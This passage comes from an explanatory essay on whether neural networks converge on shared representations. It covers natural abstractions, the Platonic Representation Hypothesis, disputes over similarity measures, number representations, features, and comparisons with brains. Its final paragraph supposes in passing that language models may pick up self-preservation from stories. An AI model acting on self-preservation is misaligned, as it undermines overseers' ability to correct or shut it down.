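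The theorem applies only if the learners agree in their predictions and in how they divide the world into parts, and if a natural latent exists, which it may not. It also doesn't limit how hard it is to extract Alice's concept from Bob's. If Bob memorised the first 20 tosses, we would have to count the heads, and with a large neural network the calculation could be far harder. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners short of memory should use natural latents directly, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the parts. They offer this as an intuition, without proof.

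Chan, Lang and Jenner published the main critique, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), before this theorem. They separated the claim that many learners use similar abstractions from Wentworth's claims about how to describe those abstractions mathematically. They objected that several key claims lacked theoretical support, that the results ignored how a learner encodes an abstraction, and that the project had produced no major empirical test in almost two years. Wentworth largely accepted the point about missing support. He had assumed that distant parts of a system would share little information, and he conceded that this isn't true in general. The 2025 theorem is more exact than the earlier work, but it doesn't deal with encoding either, and its examples are coins, dice and gases rather than trained networks.

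People's concepts also differ more than the hypothesis might suggest. A reader of Wentworth's post described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary. They misunderstood even though both groups had human brains and were thinking about the same ocean. In reply to a similar objection, Wentworth said that different minds needn't use all the same abstractions. Islanders near the equator, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims only that natural abstractions are distinct enough that two people who both have a concept of snow will have the same one. This claim is easier to defend but less useful for alignment, because an AI might lack the concept its developers need.

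### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that existing neural networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of one world, and networks trained on either could come to model that world.

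Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that push networks toward similar representations. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training a network on more tasks leaves it fewer options. Second, larger networks can represent more solutions, so if there is a best one, they are more likely to get close to it. Third, networks are biased toward simple solutions, which should keep a large network from finding a needlessly complicated way to give the same answers. The argument about tasks applies only to general-purpose systems, and Huh and colleagues accept that a program for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane might have little in common.

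They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. It consists of separate events, each of which has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A learner sees pairs of observations and learns to distinguish those that occurred close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best such learner gives observations *a* and *b* a similarity equal, apart from a constant, to

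log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

The similarity between two things is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose forks and knives each appear in one scene in ten, and both appear in one scene in twenty. By chance they would appear together in one scene in a hundred, so their similarity is log 5. A learner that only reads text also arrives at log 5, because in this example the words "fork" and "knife" occur exactly when the objects do.

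Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and images may be unable to convey some of what text can. A reviewer asked Huh and colleagues, for example, how any image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only when observations correspond one-to-one with the underlying states of the world. Otherwise, they suggest, a vision model and a language model can agree only as far as pictures and text contain the same information.

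### Counting shared neighbours

A representation is the list of numbers a trained network uses to encode an input. Researchers compare two networks by measuring representational similarity, the degree to which inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the seventh number in one has no particular relation to the seventh in the other.

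Huh and colleagues find each item's *k* nearest neighbours, the *k* other items whose representations are closest to its own, and calculate the share that two models have in common. Suppose the item is a photograph of a dog with its caption, and *k* is 2. If the nearest neighbours are a wolf and a fox in the vision model, and a wolf and a cat in the language model, the models share one neighbour out of two and score 0.5 for that item. The overall score is the average over all items.

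They first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and data. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations than weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models had representations more like those of the vision models. Longer captions also increased the similarity, as we would expect if the representations differed partly because captions leave out information.

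But the highest score between vision and language models was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, the best pair shared 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours among 1,024 items, when chance would give about 0.1. That is much too high to be a coincidence, but the models still disagreed about more than eight neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

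### The dispute over what converges

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a network's size can raise these scores regardless of what it has learned. Wider networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers. On measures that compare all the similarities at once, such as CKA, even unrelated lists look more alike as they get longer relative to the number of items. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually compare the representations in every layer of one network with those in every layer of the other, then report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance. Chance matches misled the early search for echolocation genes in much the same way.

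To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, and reran the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. They set the zero point at roughly the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceeded. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. As language models became more capable, they matched vision models more closely on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues say this refines the original hypothesis rather than refuting it, because models with the same overall layout would also share neighbours, but models can share neighbours without having the same layout.

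Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then questioned the shared neighbours too. In a pool of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Given a photograph of a car and its caption, a vision model and a language model might both pick another car because there is nothing closer. In a pool of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the pool grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools.

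Even 0.008 is thousands of times what chance would produce in a pool that size, so the models have something in common. Agreement stays roughly constant if *k* grows with the pool, so that the neighbours always make up one per cent of it. This explains why Gröger and colleagues found "local" agreement where Koepke and colleagues found only coarse agreement. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about one per cent of the pool. That is enough to test whether two models both group cars with cars, but not whether they agree on which cars are most alike.

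Koepke and colleagues also tested whether short captions explained the gap between vision and language models. They used another AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs, and found that agreement stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. With the longer captions, on a measure that compares the order of all the distances, vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement that vision models had with one another. Missing information therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Newer language models also did not continue the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported, at least when ranked by reasoning and knowledge tests.

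*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. CKA covers the whole layout and depends on distances, whereas counting neighbours covers only local parts of the layout and ignores distances. The paper therefore used a measure that covers the whole layout without depending on exact distances. For each model, it joined all the items with the set of links that has the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counted the links that two models' trees had in common. After the same correction, all 204 pairs of vision and language models still shared more links than chance would explain.

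Agreement weakened when they also required the distances to match. At one setting, a link that was 5 per cent longer in one model than in the other counted as about 0.6 of a full match. Agreement at that setting fell to 39 per cent of its original level for neighbours and 35 per cent for trees. When the requirement was ten times stricter, both fell to less than 6 per cent of their original levels.

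Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued in October that much of the disagreement arises because the measures set different standards for calling two models the same:

| Measure | What two models must agree on | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neighbours in a small pool | Which broad group of items is near each item | Order within the group, and exact distances |
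| Ten neighbours in a huge pool | Which very similar items are closest | Exact distances |
| Spanning tree | Which links join all the items most cheaply | The lengths of the links |
| Neighbours or tree, with distances | Which items are linked, and how far apart they are | Distances between items that aren't linked |
| CKA | The relative sizes of all the distances | Overall scale |

Shi and colleagues also showed that the structure shared between spanning trees is mostly local. A spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of those that the vision and language models shared. The other shared links, which join separate clusters, were more common than chance in at least 93 per cent of pairs. The models therefore seem to share some larger-scale structure too, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this sharing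 increases with model size.

Shi and colleagues also object to the correction itself. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and a correction based on the best-matching layer subtracts something close to the highest chance level of any layer. If that level rises faster with model size than the real score does, the correction can turn an upward trend into a downward one. In the LLaMA family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA, too few to establish a trend in either direction, but the result reopens the question of whether overall layouts converge.

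The trend in shared neighbours is also fragile. When Shi and colleagues left out a routine step that limits extreme values in the representations of BLOOMZ models, the trends for both CKA and shared neighbours reversed at the middle layers. The hypothesis requires both that vision and language models share coarse structure and that they share more of it as they grow, but the evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

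### Different layouts and shared concepts

These scores don't test natural abstractions directly. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about whether we can work out one learner's concept from another's, which may be possible even if the two arrange their items differently. For example, a vision model that groups cars by pose may still encode their make. Experiments that connect two models are closer to what the theorem describes. In 2022 work cited by Huh and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues used a single linear map to feed a vision model's representations into a language model, which could then caption pictures and answer questions about them well. They had to train the map, so the result is evidence that information can pass easily between the two models, but not that the models had arranged their representations in the same way.

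Even a perfect score would not show what the models represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a network responds to a horse in bad light exactly as it responds to a dog. Its internal state might represent dogs, or it might represent dogs and badly lit horses. Another network that made the same mistake would agree with it completely, so comparing the two couldn't show which it represents. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To find out what a state represents, they recommend studying how the rest of the network uses it. Developers who rely on an AI's concept of a person would need to do this, because two models could agree about everyone in a test set and both be wrong about somebody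 outside it.

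## Whether similar AI systems count as independent cases

Comparisons of AI models often cover dozens of networks, but these don't count as dozens of independent cases, just as dozens of hoofed species don't represent dozens of separate origins of hooves. Most large language models learned from overlapping collections of web text. Nearly all are transformers, a design from 2017 that lets a network relate each word in a passage directly to the words before it. Their developers read the same papers and copy one another's methods. Some models start from another model's weights, which closely resembles biological inheritance.

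Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models in their main experiments. Four are Qwen models of different sizes, three are versions of Gemma and two are LLaMA models, so in ten of the 91 pairs both models come from the same family. The models in the other pairs are still transformers trained largely on data from the web.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their Platonic Representation Hypothesis. AI researchers often want systems that reason and perform like people, so they may favour human-like designs even if others would work. A design also has to suit the available chips, a constraint known as the "hardware lottery". Either influence could make models alike even if reality favoured no particular representation.

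Shared training text could count as an environment, like the water that shaped both sharks and dolphins, or as an inheritance, since all the models get it from the same source. The better description depends on what we want to predict. If we want to know whether the next language model trained on the web will have some feature, it hardly matters that the earlier ones learned from the same pages, because the next one will too. If we want to know whether any capable system would have it, including one that learned only from cameras, then all the web-trained models are closer to a single case.

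### How language models represent numbers

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the biological term to a case where they could test the causes of convergence. They studied how language models represent the integers from 0 to 999 in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that first encode each piece of text. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into repeating waves, to look for regular cycles in the embeddings as the integers increase.

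Every family of models Fu and colleagues tested had strong cycles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, several language models with other designs, and older methods that give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it appears near. But the same periods appeared when they analysed how often each number occurs in the training text, without using a model, presumably because people write round numbers like 50 more often than numbers like 53. A model could therefore acquire the cycles just by learning how common each number is.

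To find out which models had learned something more useful, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10) from its embedding. They scored it on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The transformer scored 85, meaning the classifier was right about 87 per cent of the time. An LSTM, an older recurrent design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, stayed at chance, even though it had learned from the same text and its period-10 signal was stronger than the transformer's. The comparison slightly favours the transformer, which used a different procedure for adjusting its weights, but it still scored 72 with the LSTM's procedure.

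A simplified version of the paper's proof shows how a strong signal can be useless to a classifier. Suppose a model places each number on a line, at 5 times its last digit plus *B* times the number formed by its other digits. If *B* is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 7 fall between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a classifier can easily separate them. If *B* is 50, 47 falls at 235, 48 at 240 and 57 at 285. The numbers are now in counting order, so those ending in 7 are spread along the whole line, and no classifier of this simple kind can be right more than 10.9 per cent of the time. Yet in both versions the numbers ending in 8 are on average exactly 5 further along than those ending in 7, so the period-10 signal is equally strong. The LSTM had much the same problem, because numbers with the same last digit differed far more from each other than the last digits did.

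Fu and colleagues then varied the text that the transformer learned from, or how much of it the transformer could see at once. The cycles survived every change, but the scores for the last digit did not:

| Change | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
| Only 64 pieces of text visible at once | 72 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45 |
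| Only two pieces of text visible at once | 41 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | 29 |
| Each number redrawn at random, with overall frequencies kept | About 0 |

The cycles therefore depend only on the overall frequencies, whereas usable remainders depend on which words and other numbers appear nearby. The two looked like one shared trait but have different causes, and only the cycles, the less interesting of the two, were universal.

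The LSTM's design also affected its score, which rose from chance to 39 when the researchers added residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer. Making the LSTM shallower had no effect. Transformers also have residual connections, so some of their similarity probably comes from this shared component, much as separately evolved eyes share Pax6.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. With sums written in base 10, the models learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10. In base 15 they learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, and in base 16 the classifier stayed at chance. The periods in ordinary language models thus seem to come from humans counting in tens, and a model that learned from people who counted in fifteens would probably have different ones.

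How a model splits up numbers also matters. If it handles long numbers in blocks of three digits, it has to compute remainders, because 700 plus 600 leaves 300 in the block and carries 1. Models trained on such sums learned nearly perfect remainders under both training procedures. When all the numbers and answers fitted in a single block, the models didn't need remainders, and their representations differed with the training procedure and the random starting weights. This is good evidence that a shared pressure produces the shared form, at least among transformers. But the pressure is a particular way of writing numbers, so the result is weak evidence about systems that don't learn from decimal text.

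### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has random weights, so any similarity between two untrained networks must come from their design, their inputs or the measurement method. Usama and Chang used this as a check on their 14 models. They gave the models 800 problems in maths, science and common sense and compared their representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Trained models scored 0.612 on average, while untrained versions scored 0.864. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from the transformer design, and that training makes them less alike.

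If they are right, the likeness is closer to homology than to convergence. But they didn't correct for the flaw that Gröger and colleagues pointed out, that CKA scores rise with the length of the lists. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation of how large this effect is. For two sets of random lists of equal length, the expected score simplifies to

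*p* / (*p* + *n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of inputs and *p* is the length of each list. With 800 problems and lists of 4,096 numbers, a common length in models of this size, the result is 0.84. Lists of 2,000 numbers would give 0.71. Two sets of random numbers with nothing in common could therefore score nearly as high as the untrained networks did. The trained models could score lower because the numbers in a trained network's lists tend to vary together, which makes the lists behave as if they were shorter. The gap between 0.864 and 0.612 may therefore partly reflect a difference in how much the measure inflates each figure.

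Similarities among the inputs can also inflate the score. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the first layers of image networks on 20 pictures. Two networks with heavily randomised weights scored 0.99, while a trained network and a further-trained version of it scored 0.95. Pictures with similar pixels remain similar after passing through a random layer, so the randomised networks matched without having anything useful in common. After Cui and colleagues subtracted the resemblance among the pictures, the randomised pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

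Still, the flaws in CKA probably don't explain the whole result. Usama and Chang also counted shared nearest neighbours, a measure that doesn't rise with the length of the lists in the same way. Untrained models again scored higher than trained ones, at 0.592 against 0.435. This measure may also have the second flaw, since similar wording could make two problems neighbours even in an untrained network. The experiment is good evidence that a high raw score needn't come from learning, but weaker evidence that learning makes models less alike.

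Other results from the same study suggest that the models are more alike in how they process questions than in how they answer them. Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the point where a classifier could first predict whether the answer would be right. The similarity score was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed than on those that most solved, although the pattern reversed for maths. Greater similarity on failed problems fits poorly with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which implies that models should be most alike where they have represented the world correctly.

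Vision models give a different result. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, showed 22,248 pictures of objects to 162 models and reduced each model's pattern of similarities between the pictures to 50 dimensions. One dimension might be high for animals and another for a certain texture. The researchers then scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, using shuffled pictures to correct for chance. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so here the sharing did depend on learning.

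Mahner and colleagues also could not trace the sharing to one inherited design. They compared 64 models of four types, all trained on the same labelled photographs, and found no reliable difference between the types. The most widely shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by what they were, while people could find no pattern in 78 per cent of the least shared ones. But even the highest sharing score was 0.54, well below the 0.84 typically reached by repeated analyses of a single model, and the unshared dimensions contributed as much to each model's overall pattern as the shared ones.

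### Features and circuits

Whole-model scores can't show whether two networks work the same way inside. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features (what their units detect) and circuits (how the networks combine those features). Their evidence included curve-detecting units they had found in several image networks, but they presented the claim as speculative.

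Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda tested universality in 2023 on small networks that learned group operations, which are rules for combining two elements of a set into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. A network can add hours by turning each one into an angle and adding the angles. Versions of this method differ in how many times the full set of hours goes round the circle. The networks used the same general method but settled on different versions of it, and learned them in different orders, even when only their random starting weights differed. Universality therefore held only for the general method. Networks that differed only in their starting weights were far more alike in origin than any two species, and the differences in what they learned can't be due to data or design.

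Researchers often look for features in large language models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity at any moment using a few features from a large dictionary. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The shared dictionary accounted for an average of 80.3 per cent of the variation in the models' activity, compared with 83.1 per cent when each model had its own. The activity of the shared features was also 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as that of features matched across separately trained dictionaries.

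The result is impressive, but the training method created some of the sharing. It rewarded the dictionary for using one model's features to reconstruct another model's activity, and for half of the training it selected the active features using all four models jointly. Ognev and colleagues say they have established only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these models. The result shows that a common description is possible with little loss, but not that researchers studying each model separately would have arrived at the same description.

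When researchers do train separate dictionaries, most of the features fail to match. That isn't good evidence against universality either, because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two dictionaries for the same model can differ just because their training started from different random weights. Until the method is more repeatable, a failed match between two models may only reflect the method. And since all four of Ognev and colleagues' models are transformers trained on human text, even a perfect match would leave open whether the features came from the world or from what the models have in common.

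### Brains

Brains offer a better test of independence, since they differ from artificial networks in both wiring and how they learn. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images, varying the model's size, the amount of training and the type of training image. They compared the models with brain scans of eight people, who had each looked at 10,000 photographs, and with faster recordings of brain activity from four others. For each model, they fitted a linear map from its representations to the brain activity and measured how well the map predicted activity for new pictures.

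Before training, the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was 0.03. After training, the average in the largest model was 0.09, and the correlation at the best-predicted point in the brain was about 0.45. About a third of the final average was therefore present before the model had learned anything. Noise in the brain scans limits how high the scores can go, but an average of 0.09 still leaves nearly all the measured activity unexplained. Among models with the same training, the score rose only slightly with size, from 0.096 for one with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion.

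The order of processing also matched. Early layers best predicted the brain's first responses to a picture, and later layers best predicted its later ones. Representations like those in the first visual areas appeared early in training, while those resembling the prefrontal cortex took much longer. This is some evidence for a more specific similarity than a single score can show. However, DINOv3 processes images in successive stages by design, and Raugel and colleagues tested no other family of models.

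The type of training image bears most directly on whether the models are independent cases. DINOv3's usual training pictures include public Instagram posts and street views, so people had already chosen what to photograph. Raugel and colleagues also trained models on 10 million satellite images or 10 million microscope images of cells, which are very unlike what people see. Both sets of models still became more similar to the brain as they trained. Models trained on the same number of ordinary photographs became more similar still, in early visual areas as well as in the prefrontal cortex. Some of the similarity therefore seems to come from properties that very different kinds of image share, and some from training on images of what people see.

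Mahner and colleagues found a similar connection in monkeys. Across the 162 vision models, those whose dimensions were more widely shared also better predicted activity in the macaque visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.74. Macaques, unlike humans, didn't take or label the photographs. But humans and macaques inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor, so they are closer to one biological case than two. Many of the models had also learned to sort pictures into categories that people chose, which could have made them more human-like.

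The evidence for language models is less consistent. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies and concluded that larger and more capable models tend to resemble the brain more. But when one of those studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the apparent benefit of size shrank or reversed. Another found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, resembled the brain almost as much as models trained on billions.

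Even a strong resemblance between language models and human brains would be weaker evidence of convergence than a similar resemblance in vision. Language models learn from sentences that human brains produced, and those sentences reflect how people group things and which ideas they connect. A model that learns to predict them may pick up some of this organisation, just as it may pick up self-preservation from stories. Photographers choose what is in the photographs that vision models learn from, but they don't determine the shapes of the trees in them.
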